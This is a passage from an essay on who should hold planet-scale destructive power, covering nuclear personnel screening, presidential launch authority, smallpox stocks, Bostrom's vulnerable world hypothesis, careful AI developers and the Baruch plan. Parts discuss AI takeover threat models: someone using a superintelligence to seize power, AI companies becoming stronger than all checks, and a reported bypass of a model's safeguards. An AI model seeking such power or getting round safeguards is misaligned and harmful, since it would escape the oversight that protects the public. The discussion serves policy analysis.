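Someone whose investigation isn't finished can serve with interim certification, but two such people can't form a two-person team. The rule is evidently based on the idea that pairing people helps only if they don't share the same weakness.

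At the end of 2016 the program covered 10,603 people, according to GAO's *Defense Nuclear Enterprise* (2017), a report by Congress's audit agency. Another 36,464 air force guards came under a separate standard. The program had been far larger during the Cold War. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, collected the Defense Department's yearly figures for removals:

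| Year | People in the program | Removals | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1984 | 103,832 | 3,766 | 3.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the whole period commanders removed about 66,000 people. Drug abuse accounted for 30 percent of the removals and alcohol for about 11 percent. Most of the rest were for mental or behavioural problems, criminal convictions and poor attitude. Abrams thinks removals later fell mainly because the armed forces introduced drug testing in 1981.

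These numbers are hard to interpret because they count only the people commanders caught. A low rate could mean that the staff were reliable or that commanders weren't looking very hard. The removal of 1,900 people in 1990, some of them for lack of motivation, doesn't show that at least 1,900 unstable people were still serving at any one time that year, as Abrams concluded. When he raised similar concerns in 1985, a Defense Department spokesman said the military was satisfied with its program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1985). The spokesman could have cited the same figures as evidence that screening worked.

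Abrams is more convincing about the people the screening wrongly passed, including three men who went on to kill themselves or others. In January 1989 a young Marine killed himself while guarding nuclear weapons at the Bangor submarine base in Washington State. He had been behaving strangely for weeks and talking about suicide, but nobody had reported it. That July a technician who helped operate a submarine's missiles murdered an elderly couple. In January 1990 another missile technician killed two crewmates and a shop clerk, and then himself. People around him knew that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered gun and claimed to be a trained assassin.

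Colleagues often keep quiet, which Schouten (2019), in *NC3 Insider Threats*, calls a major challenge in every attempt to find dangerous insiders. Defenders of institutions can fairly reply that they never expected screening to catch everyone. The two-person rule exists to prevent anyone from launching a missile alone, and none of these men could have done so.

The Energy Department, which builds the warheads, ran a separate program for staff who had access to large quantities of weapons material or held certain other sensitive posts. The Oak Ridge Institute for Science and Education's *Personnel Security Assurance Program* (2001), which covers 1992 to 2000, reports that generally under 5 percent of each year's removals involved doubts about someone's loyalty, trustworthiness or reliability. Most removals were due to retirement, late paperwork or a job change. Because this figure is a share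 of removals, while Abrams's percentages are shares of everyone enrolled, comparing them can't show which department had more reliable staff.

Screening can also become an end in itself. GAO reports that reviews in 2014 found the military's reliability programs too complicated, with inspections so frequent and intrusive that units concentrated on passing them rather than on whether their people were reliable. That year the air force also discovered that dozens of missile officers in Montana had been involved in cheating on proficiency tests, on which they felt they needed perfect scores. Pettit has long argued that rules designed for knaves can make decent people behave worse, a drawback of Hume's advice that Hume didn't mention. The armed forces have since simplified their procedures, which seems sensible.

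### The person nobody screens

The manual's list of posts ranges from submarine commanders to crane operators but doesn't include the president. A missile officer who drank as Nixon did would lose access to the weapons, at least for a while. Voters choose the president, but they don't see the candidates' medical records, and they can't vote again for four years.

In 1973, Harold Hering noticed a gap in the checks on a president's power to order a nuclear launch. He was an air force major who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam and was training to launch Minuteman missiles. After a class, he asked his teacher how he could know that a launch order "came from a sane president". Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?* quotes him as saying he had assumed there were checks to stop one man from ordering a launch on a whim.

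The air force took Hering off the course. He appealed for two years, arguing that his oath required him to obey only lawful orders, so he had to know how to recognise one. The air force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". He answered that he did need to know, "because I am a human being". He lost the appeal and had to leave the service. He became a long-distance truck driver and then a counsellor for the Salvation Army. Decades later he told Slate that he still missed flying and that he would ask the question again.

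The air force had a reason for refusing to answer. A crew underground knows almost nothing about the crisis, and if every officer had to be satisfied that the president was sane before launching, nobody could count on the weapons being fired when they were needed. But the refusal exposed a flaw in the design, which is that the crew can use a launch code to verify who sent an order but not whether that person is thinking clearly.

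Requiring four officers to agree protects well against one bad officer, because the other three will probably refuse. It gives much less protection against a genuine order from a deranged president, because that order reaches all four together. If *p* is the chance that a president gives such an order and *q* is the chance that the crews obey it, the risk is *p* × *q*. The air force trains its crews to bring *q* as close to 1 as possible.

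During Nixon's last months in office, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger reportedly asked commanders to check with him before carrying out any unusual order from the president. This may have been wise, but it had no clear basis in law, and Nixon could have dismissed him at any time. Slovic and McDermott hoped for a similar check in 2026 when they addressed their warning about the war with Iran to senior officials as well as Congress.

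Officers have a duty to refuse a plainly illegal order. At a Senate hearing in 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded US nuclear forces, said he would have declined to proceed with one. When a senator asked what would happen next, Kehler said he didn't know exactly. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), however, states that the advisers must transmit the order and carry it out.

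Defenders of sole authority usually begin with speed. Congress could not assemble during a missile's half-hour flight, whereas preplanned responses let a president launch before most of the attacking warheads have landed, as the Congressional Research Service explains. But this argument concerns retaliation. A president considering a first strike usually chooses the moment and could wait for a vote, except perhaps when an enemy seems about to launch. Even after a warning, there may be other options. Dumbacher discusses a proposal for the president to decide during an attack but order the military to hold its response until a set hour, though she doubts that the military would adopt it.

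Deterrence is a better argument for letting the president order first use without Congress. Some American allies rely on the threat that the United States would use nuclear weapons on their behalf. Requiring a vote would weaken that threat, because an enemy might gamble that Congress would argue for a week and then vote no. Whether this outweighs the danger of an impulsive president depends on how likely each is, and no one has good estimates of either.

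Another argument is that the decision to launch should stay under elected control. If a general could veto a launch, an unelected officer could overrule the elected president, which Truman wanted to prevent. This seems right about generals, but it doesn't count against involving Congress, which is also elected and has the constitutional power to declare war.

Reformers have mostly concentrated on first strikes. Edward Markey and six other senators introduced the U.S. Senate's *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (2025), which went to the Foreign Relations Committee, and Ted Lieu introduced a companion bill in the House. According to the Council for a Livable World, the bills are meant to require authorisation from Congress before a nuclear strike. Markey also drafted an amendment, the U.S. Senate's *Restriction on First-Use Nuclear Strikes* (2025), which states that war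 must be decided on by the people's representatives, "not by a single person". Representative Scott Peters of California has a separate bill to prevent a reckless first strike. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed that the defense secretary should confirm that a first-strike order is valid and the attorney general should confirm that it is legal. Their plan is faster than a vote in Congress, but the president appoints both officials and can fire them.

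It is unclear whether Congress can impose such limits. Supporters argue that if Congress can raise and fund the armed forces, it can also decide how the president may use the weapons it pays for. A summary of the *Nuclear First Strike Security Act of 2025* from Rep. Scott Peters' office says the Constitution leaves room for this. Opponents reply that the commander in chief decides how to fight. The Federation of American Scientists' *President's Power to Use Nuclear Weapons, & More from CRS* called the question unresolved. Courts have usually avoided disputes between Congress and the president over war.

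None of these bills has become law, and the president still had sole authority to order a nuclear strike when Peters (2026) argued for his bill in April in *Nuclear war shouldn't come down to just one person*. *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) includes testimony in which a senior Pentagon official said the department was increasing the nuclear options available to the president.

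### The last two stocks of smallpox

In one civilian case, an international body provides the outside check. Smallpox killed roughly three in ten people it infected, and perhaps 300 million in the twentieth century alone. After the World Health Organization (WHO) declared it eradicated in 1980, laboratories around the world destroyed their samples or handed them over. Since the mid-1980s, only two laboratories have officially kept the virus, one in the United States and one in Russia. A WHO committee reviews their research on the live virus, and inspectors visit both sites, normally every two years.

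Two laboratories were meant to hold the remaining smallpox virus only temporarily. In 1986, experts advising the WHO recommended destroying the stocks, and in 1996 its member states set a deadline of June 1999. They then postponed it, and in 2002 they allowed both laboratories to keep the virus for research without a fixed end date. The member states have reconsidered the question many times since, and both laboratories still have the virus.

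Those who want to destroy the remaining stocks of smallpox virus say the world has little left to learn from them, because scientists have published the virus's genetic sequence and the vaccine uses a different virus. They add that any remaining stock could escape or be stolen. Defenders of the stocks answer that researchers need the live virus to test new drugs and vaccines, and that other samples may exist. In 2014 workers found forgotten vials in a government laboratory near Washington. In 2018 a Canadian team published its method for building the related horsepox virus from mail-order DNA. If somebody could rebuild smallpox, destroying the stocks would give less protection, and there would also be less need to keep them.

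No known outbreak has come from either official smallpox stock in some forty years, which supports institutional control, but the Soviet record counts heavily against it. The Soviet Union gave the eradication campaign huge amounts of vaccine and became one of the two approved custodians. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of its secret weapons program, later said it had meanwhile been producing smallpox by the ton for use in war. WHO inspectors could examine the safety of a laboratory the government showed them but had no power to search the rest of the country.

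International institutions still have little power. The WHO can't seize a sample or punish a government that refuses to cooperate, and in January 2025 the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving the organisation. One person with access to a vial can also use it without anyone else's agreement. Schouten discusses Bruce Ivins, the army anthrax researcher whom the FBI blamed for the letters that killed five people in 2001. Ivins had legitimate access to the bacteria and lost it only after the attacks.

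### Checks that the holder can't switch off

The institutional view has to assume that its checks are independent of the person who holds the power. The official who certifies a missile officer is reasonably independent, because the officer can't dismiss the official. The president's cabinet is much less so. Under the Twenty-fifth Amendment, the vice president and a majority of the cabinet can declare a president unable to serve, but the president picked nearly all of them, probably for their loyalty. Hume's point about parties applies here too, since people who owe their jobs to the same leader may all excuse behaviour that each would condemn in a stranger.

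The checks must also be stronger than the holder when they are needed. In June 2026 the House voted 215 to 208, and the Senate 50 to 48, to order American troops out of the war with Iran. *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026) reports that the war went on because the resolution didn't have the force of law. Congress was independent of the president and had the motive Madison hoped for, but it chose a tool that couldn't bind him. *Hold Fast* contrasts this with the Supreme Court's decision in December 2025, which stopped the president from sending National Guard troops into Chicago. Courts can evidently restrain a president when they have weeks to do it, but a nuclear launch would be over before a judge could rule on it.

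Supervision by superiors can't check everyone, because every chain of command has someone at the top. Madison's answer was to have the branches of government watch one another. The United States has a good chain of command for its nuclear weapons, but the checks between branches on their use are incomplete. It could probably complete them for first strikes by requiring a vote of Congress that the military would have to verify before acting. No such check looks possible for retaliation within minutes, which gives someone who holds the institutional view another reason to take vulnerable missiles off high alert.

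Even if every institution has another to check it, the checks only work while the institutions are roughly equal in power. An institution that became stronger than its legislature, its courts and its foreign rivals combined, as some people fear an AI company might, could leave all these checks in place and obey them only when it wanted to.

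## The view that one careful holder is safer than many

Some people accept the danger of a single holder with overwhelming power because they expect something worse without one. Refusing to build a dangerous capability does not stop others from building it. If somebody will have the power anyway, the practical question is who should have it, and a single careful holder has a great advantage over many because it can keep the capability away from everybody else.

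### Inventions that destroy their inventors

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives the most general argument for this view. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning moderately harmful or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody could uninvent it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided drawing one through luck, not care.

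His main illustration is an imagined history in which anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to make that only nine states have the weapons. But physicists did not know this when they started. In the imagined history, Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why. Governments close physics departments, but the expelled students try to guess the secret, and nobody can ban metal. Hundreds of people each destroy a city, out of hatred, for ransom or to see what happens.

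Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. That condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law, even when more than 99 percent of people strongly oppose what they are doing.
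- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many want money, power or status, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

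Bostrom distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the apocalyptic residual can do it | Nuclear bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Policing that stops attacks beforehand, in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain by doing something devastating | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate | An authority able to restrain states |
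| 2b | A great many actors each gain by doing a little damage | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | An authority able to make every state do its part |
| 0 | Everyone agrees to use a technology that has a hidden, devastating flaw | A physics experiment that converts the planet into strange matter | More caution by whoever gets there first, and by those who follow |

Type 0 vulnerabilities, in which a technology causes catastrophe by accident, are a poor argument for a single holder. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb test to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium contributed to the reaction when they had assumed it would not. A careful holder can make that kind of mistake, and if it has already silenced its rivals, there may be nobody left to correct it.

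In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Michael Nielsen (2023) uses an imagined planet to argue that the hypothesis isn't too fanciful to matter. The planet's air is carbon dioxide, and its sand is magnesium with a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants would never have seen a fire, but once they understood enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, one of them could set the whole surface alight. Nielsen, a scientist who had long assumed that Earth was a "friendly world" where nothing like this could happen, now takes the other possibility seriously. His example shows that a world can be vulnerable without anyone suspecting it, though it doesn't establish whether ours is.

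### From vulnerability to an enforcer

Bostrom considers four responses. People could stop inventing, but that would mean ending creative work nearly everywhere, and he counts permanent stagnation as itself a catastrophe. He does favour slowing the most dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. This would delay the danger but give no lasting safety against a weapon that always beats the defence.

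People's motives could also change, but Bostrom is pessimistic about how much this would help, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a new weapon could take anywhere from one willing killer to a million to devastate civilisation, with each tenfold step in that range equally likely. Halving the number of willing killers covers only log₁₀ 2, or about 0.3, of one step out of six, so it removes about 5 percent of the risk. Bostrom's own rough estimate is 5 or 10 percent.

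That leaves policing and global governance. To show what sufficient policing might look like, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software scans the recordings and sends anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 percent of world output.

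Policing within countries isn't enough, because a state that refused to watch its citizens could be the source of a pandemic that killed billions elsewhere. Somebody would have to compel that state to watch them, and also stop states from attacking one another, perhaps by ordering them all to dismantle their nuclear weapons. Bostrom suggests that the global institution might keep its own arsenal in case a state broke the agreement.

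Here the theory about technology becomes an argument for concentrating power in one holder. Bostrom writes that, as far as this argument goes, the holder could be a superpower rather than a world government, if it were dominant enough to impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency. It would also need the means in advance. A blogger might explain how to turn a laboratory's latest result into a weapon, leaving only days or hours to respond, which is too little time to build a surveillance system.

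Bostrom presents all this as a *pro tanto* reason for stronger policing and governance, meaning that other considerations may outweigh it.

### An argument its author could not answer

Michael Huemer, a philosopher at the University of Colorado, came to a similar conclusion against his own inclinations. Until shortly before he wrote *The Case for Tyranny* (2020), he thought there were no very strong arguments against libertarianism, the view that the state should leave people alone as far as possible.

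He expects technology to keep growing more potent, so that its users can produce larger effects, and more efficient, so that those effects take less money, time and skill. He also expects it to remain "pervertable", because a tool that does great good can usually do great harm. A device that lets an amateur design the perfect kitten would also let an amateur design a virus as contagious as Covid-19 and as deadly as AIDS. If these trends continue long enough, one person will be able to destroy everything cheaply.

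Huemer's argument assumes only that people are diverse, not that they are wicked. If one person in a billion wanted to destroy everything, that would be about eight people. When a reader suggested training people to be good, Huemer replied that evolution and upbringing already discourage suicide and murder. They have made both rare, but not rare enough for a world in which any one of eight billion people could kill everybody.

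Huemer weighs three remedies. Governments could restrict the most dangerous technologies, as they do with nuclear weapons, but they may not recognise every danger in time. Inventors could build defences, but destruction is usually cheaper. He recalls the American defence secretary Robert McNamara telling the Soviets that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The third remedy is to watch everyone all the time, so that others can step in when somebody starts trying to destroy the world. Beneath these he writes "A better alternative . . . ?" and asks readers to fill it in.

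The title is a self-deprecating joke, since he defends neither prison camps nor censorship. He is looking for a way out of an argument that troubles him.

The argument has two gaps. First, potency and efficiency don't always rise together. Eighty years after the first nuclear bomb, it still takes a state to build one. Biology is more worrying, as a small team showed by rebuilding horsepox from mail-order DNA, but even there the trend is some distance from a weapon that kills everyone. Second, and more important here, constant watching does not require a single watcher. Huemer says that officials "especially" should be watched, which sounds more like a society in which everyone can see everyone else than like one careful holder. Huemer's premises lead to a single enforcer only if one adds Bostrom's point about the state that refuses to join in.

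### Foxes and lions

John Locke thought it foolish to want an absolute king for protection from one's neighbours. He compared this to guarding against polecats and foxes but feeling safe being eaten by a lion. His objection also applies to an authority that could watch everyone and overrule every state. It would itself have the power to harm the whole planet, and would probably be the most powerful authority there had ever been.

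Bostrom concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology or interest group captured it, the new rulers might never let anyone try an alternative. He also admits that a surveillance system built for emergencies would be "turnkey totalitarianism", which someone could later switch on. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* warns that rulers with an advantage in AI could use it to entrench themselves, and any harm they did might last a very long time.

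He replies that the enforcer needs only a narrow power, the ability to stop acts that nearly everyone abhors. He adds that a system built slowly in calm times might be safer than one that frightened governments rush to build after a city has burned, and might make the rushed one unnecessary. Its designers could also require several independent parties to approve before it operated, and show officials only the information they need. Nielsen sketches a related idea he calls provably beneficial surveillance.

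The reply about timing is good if the surveillance is coming anyway. The reply about narrowness is much weaker, because a camera that can detect someone assembling a bomb can also detect someone printing a leaflet. The rules, not the equipment, would have to keep the surveillance narrow. Requiring several parties' permission would be a real protection, but it works by taking the power away from any single holder.

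Bostrom's definition of devastation, which includes an event that kills 15 percent of humanity, also weakens his argument in a way he doesn't discuss. Humanity could recover from such an event, terrible as that would be, but it might never recover if a tyrant captured a world government. Someone who cares mainly about the very long run could therefore prefer a vulnerable world to a protected one, unless the vulnerability threatened extinction. And if no defence ever removes the vulnerability, the enforcer has to remain trustworthy forever.

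### Careful developers

People who build advanced AI make a more modest version of the argument, without calling for a world government. They say powerful AI is coming whatever any one company does, so it's better for careful companies and democratic countries to lead.

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) expects that if progress continues for only another year or two, companies will probably have "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He warns that in the wrong hands it could be "the ultimate tool of autocracy". In an earlier essay, which Quartz quotes, he called humanity's passage through this period "both turbulent and inevitable".

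If powerful AI is inevitable, abstaining achieves little. A careful company that takes part can at least make its own systems safer, delay releasing the most dangerous ones and show governments what to regulate. Amodei applies the same reasoning to countries. He thinks democracies should arm themselves with AI but, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he would rule out uses "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries". The Decoder adds that his main worry about autonomous weapons is that too few people would control them. A drone army might obey an unlawful order that soldiers would refuse. Scarry makes a similar point about missiles.

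The trouble is that every contender thinks it is the careful one. If five companies each believe they are the most careful, at least four are wrong. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that the ambition to be the one who controls powerful AI has a "ring of power" dynamic, according to Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*. Truthdig objects that Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei praise democracy but have never asked the public whether to build the technology. UIC Law Library's *Navigating the Anthropic CEO’s Technological Adolescence* criticises Amodei for casting Anthropic as the "honest broker" among negligent rivals. Other critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, and point to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon.

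Anthropic's defenders can answer that outsiders don't have to take its word, because they can look for conduct that goes against a company's own commercial interest, such as holding back a product it could sell or asking for rules that bind itself. Amodei has asked for such rules. He wants independent experts to test the most capable models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wants the government to have the power to block a model that fails. This is to his credit, but it means that even a leading advocate of careful developers doesn't think their care is enough without an institution to check them.

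A harder problem is that someone within a democracy could use superintelligence to become a dictator. *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* describes a scenario in which the Pentagon's research agency develops the first superintelligence and the head of the training programme decides to seize power. The paper argues that whoever controls such a system can defeat any opposition, so the default outcome is a global dictatorship, whichever country develops it first. This seems right if one person can take control of the system. A democracy could try to prevent that by building the system to respond to courts and legislators, as Amodei wants for autonomous weapons. But legislatures are slow, and these safeguards would have to be designed before the system existed.

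### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic has already had to choose who may use a dangerous model. In April 2026 it decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding flaws in software. Thieves could use those flaws to break in, but the software's owners could also fix them if they knew about them. Fortune (2026) reported that, through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. The purpose, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, was to give defenders a head start.

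In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. By then the original partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that Anthropic chose organisations for which a successful attack could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each organisation also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

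Ten days later the US government overruled Anthropic's choice. It ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the newer Mythos 5 and from Fable 5, a version for the general public with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic couldn't immediately separate those users from the rest, so it shut off both models for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and it considered the bypass minor. It said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

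The government later lifted the restrictions, and Anthropic restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations. The latest version is still available only to organisations Anthropic has vetted, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

This is decent evidence for the careful-developer argument. Anthropic held back a model it could have sold more widely, and its first partners used the time to find thousands of flaws. Its criteria were sensible, but Anthropic both wrote and applied them, so a company's staff decided which countries' water and power suppliers got help first. In June, two would-be careful holders also disagreed, and outsiders had no good way of telling which was right because the government hadn't published its evidence. A cyberattack model probably falls well short of planet-scale power, but a dispute like this over a model that had such power would be much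 more alarming.

The head start was short as well. Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months. By the time of Mythos 5.2, Anthropic listed OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber at 61 percent on a cybersecurity test. Its own previous Mythos had scored 61.7 percent, although the two companies' tasks were different. Leading carefully gave defenders some months, but then their safety again depended on other developers' actions.

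### Racing to be first

A leader whose advantage lasts only months has to keep racing to stay ahead, and this may create the danger that justified racing. Bostrom mentions in a note that a leading developer might have to choose between launching its AI before it is safe and giving up its lead to someone who will take greater risks.

The first nuclear bomb is the best historical example. Many of the scientists who built it justified their work by saying that Nazi Germany might get one first. Joseph Rotblat left the project in late 1944 after learning that Germany had never come close, but the others carried on, even after Germany surrendered. Bostrom also imagines that the scientists had found a 1 percent chance that the first explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to rule it out. They would have wanted to wait, but they might well have gone ahead because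 they feared that Hitler would not wait.

An invented example shows when joining a race helps. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent if a careless developer leads and 10 percent if a careful one does. If the careful one joins and has a 40 percent chance of leading, the overall risk falls from 20 to 16 percent. But if the extra competition makes everyone cut corners and adds 5 points to the risk whoever leads, the total is 21 percent, slightly worse than if the careful developer had stayed out. Any defence of joining therefore has to assume that the added pressure is small.

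Nielsen doubts that one careful holder is safer than many. He thinks early warnings about AI inspired several "very power-oriented people" to start what became the leading companies. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that much well-meant work on making AI follow its makers' intentions also speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Something similar can happen between countries. Seth Herd, who writes about AI risk, noted in an online comment that most people following the matter thought China had not so far been racing to build AI as capable as people. He warned that foreign powers would have little choice but to race if American intentions looked hostile.

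Developers reply that the race is already under way, so one company's withdrawal would only remove a participant that argues for caution. Amodei says other companies have been moving toward positions that Anthropic took earlier. This is a fair defence for a company deciding today whether to stay, particularly if it uses its influence to press for rules that slow everyone. It is much less convincing as a reason for having started, or for talking about the race as though nobody were taking part in it. A company that calls the race inevitable while spending billions on winning it is helping to keep the race going.

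### One controller or many

In *How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* (2026), a debate with a writer who goes by cousin_it, Herd also argues that giving everybody an AI capable of taking over the world would be riskier than leaving one person in charge of such an AI. He says handing out such AI differs from handing out guns because it can invent new weapons and build still more capable AI. The result would be stable only if defence beat attack in every kind of conflict, since the most vicious user could exploit any exception.

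An earlier essay, *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by betraying the others, although all would do better if they all cooperated. People who play repeatedly can learn to cooperate because they can punish a betrayal in the next round. Herd thinks that with many holders of this kind of AI there would be no next round, because the first to attack would probably win.

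Whether that's true depends mostly on what happens to the attacker. Suppose one of two rivals has an 80 percent chance of surviving if it strikes first and a 20 percent chance if the other does. If *q* is the chance that the other will strike, waiting gives a survival chance of 1 − 0.8*q*, which is worse than 80 percent once *q* exceeds a quarter. So each has reason to attack if it thinks the other is even moderately likely to. With ten rivals, each only 3 percent likely to strike, the chance that at least one will is already above a quarter. Now suppose the victim can always retaliate, so that a first striker has only a 5 percent chance of surviving. Then waiting is never worse than striking, however suspicious the two are. Many strategists think that missile submarines created this kind of stability between the superpowers by the mid-1960s. Herd in effect claims that advanced AI would destroy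 that stability.

In the debate, cousin_it replies that the world's defences improve along with its weapons. A small group would most likely use weapons that copy themselves, such as germs and computer worms, and defences against these are improving. Cousin_it concedes that someone in a basement might still invent a device that could be used to hold the world to ransom, but thinks rule by overlords is a much more certain danger.

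Herd is less worried about overlords, partly because he thinks secure power tends to improve people. He also guesses that less than 1 percent of humanity is sadistic towards others in general, though he admits that malevolent people are over-represented in positions of power. That admission weakens his case a good deal, because his case depends on the share of sadists among people likely to win a struggle for total control.

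Some arrangements fall between the two endings. As one commenter pointed out, companies already give the public wide access to AI while keeping control of what it will do. For example, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, but Fable has safeguards that block some of the riskier work. This kind of restricted access prevents many of the dangers of giving everyone an unrestricted system, but it leaves the company, or whoever can command the company, in charge.

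Herd and cousin_it agree that nobody should build AI that simply obeys one person or everyone. They would prefer either to build no superintelligence or to build one with good values of its own. Herd defends the single controller only as the lesser danger if those options fail.

Comparing a world with one holder to a world with many leaves out how the world would get to a single holder. The leading holder would have to stop everyone behind it, and Herd himself expects that to be risky or bloody. The United States was once in this position, as the only country with nuclear weapons. In a speech quoted in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the philosopher Bertrand Russell had warned that cities would be left in ruins unless the world abolished war. In the late 1940s he argued for using the threat of war to make the Soviet Union accept international control of the bomb. The American government did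 not do this, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949. To remain the only holder, the United States would probably have had to threaten its recent ally with war, and to fight if the threat failed.

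## The view that the power must be divided or jointly owned

In 1946, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and it considered letting an international body own the means of making them so that no country could have them to itself. Some people still favor joint ownership of any power that could harm the whole planet. Others would leave the power with several holders and rely on them to keep one another in check. Both groups oppose giving it to a single holder, however careful, because nobody else could stop that holder if it went wrong.

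### Owning the mines

In January 1946 the American secretary of state asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, how the world might control atomic energy. The committee turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power agency. One was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. Their study, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is better known as the Acheson–Lilienthal report. The consultants concluded unanimously that the obvious solution, a treaty banning the bomb with inspectors to enforce it, offered "no prospect of security".

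The consultants' main reason was rivalry between nations. Each government would develop atomic energy itself and promise not to build bombs, but each would suspect the others of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too. The technology made this worse, because much of the work for a power station is the same as the work for a bomb. An inspector who found a country running a reactor would have to work out what it meant to do with the plutonium. Inspectors would also have to know as much as the engineers they were watching, because they could not look for a kind of factory they had never heard of. The consultants doubted that people with that knowledge would want the job. A single plant for separating uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would spend their days checking instruments and questioning staff in a country that resented them.

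To remove the rivalry, the consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, should do all the dangerous work itself. They counted an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems of making a bomb, which are getting the raw material, producing enough plutonium or uranium-235, and turning that into a weapon. Their list came to this:

- mining and refining uranium and, to a lesser extent, thorium
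- enriching uranium
- running the reactors that make plutonium and the plants that extract it
- research on atomic explosives

The Authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run the mines, refineries and plants. Countries and companies could still use radioactive tracers, small research reactors and eventually some power stations under licence, with fuel that the Authority had "denatured" to make it unsuitable for bombs. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they said it was for. Inspectors would therefore only have to find "an operation that should not be going on at all", rather than judge a government's intentions.

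This was a clever design, and I-beams of it survive in later thinking about arms control, but parts of it rested on bad information.

 

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) point out in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing doesn't work the way the consultants believed, so the licensed power stations would have been more dangerous than they looked. Prospectors also later found uranium in places where nobody had expected it.

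The Authority could not have defended its plants against the country they stood in, and the consultants wanted no more than a token guard. They proposed instead to spread the plants and stockpiles among many countries, so that if one government seized those on its soil, the others would still have the ones on theirs. The plan therefore relied on a balance of power among countries in case joint ownership collapsed.

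### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the plan to the United Nations. *The Baruch Plan*, a study for Congress (Wu, 1972), reports that the consultants thought a country that seized a plant would need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat. The rest of the world could use that time to go to war with conventional weapons. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, and he wanted the plan to include penalties.

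In his speech of June 1946, published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no country should be able to use its Security Council veto to protect itself. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended. Wu reports that both of their groups had opposed it, apparently because they thought it politically unworkable. Baruch also gave way to mining interests on ownership, and proposed that the Authority should have "dominion" over raw materials, with different arrangements for different deposits.

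Baruch had a point about the veto, since a rule is a poor check on the most powerful members if they can suspend it for themselves. But the only punishment likely to stop a great power was war, and other countries could go to war without the Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe therefore think the veto Baruch fought over probably had no strategic value. The United States had also insisted on a veto when it helped found the United Nations, because it didn't want other countries to send American troops into battle.

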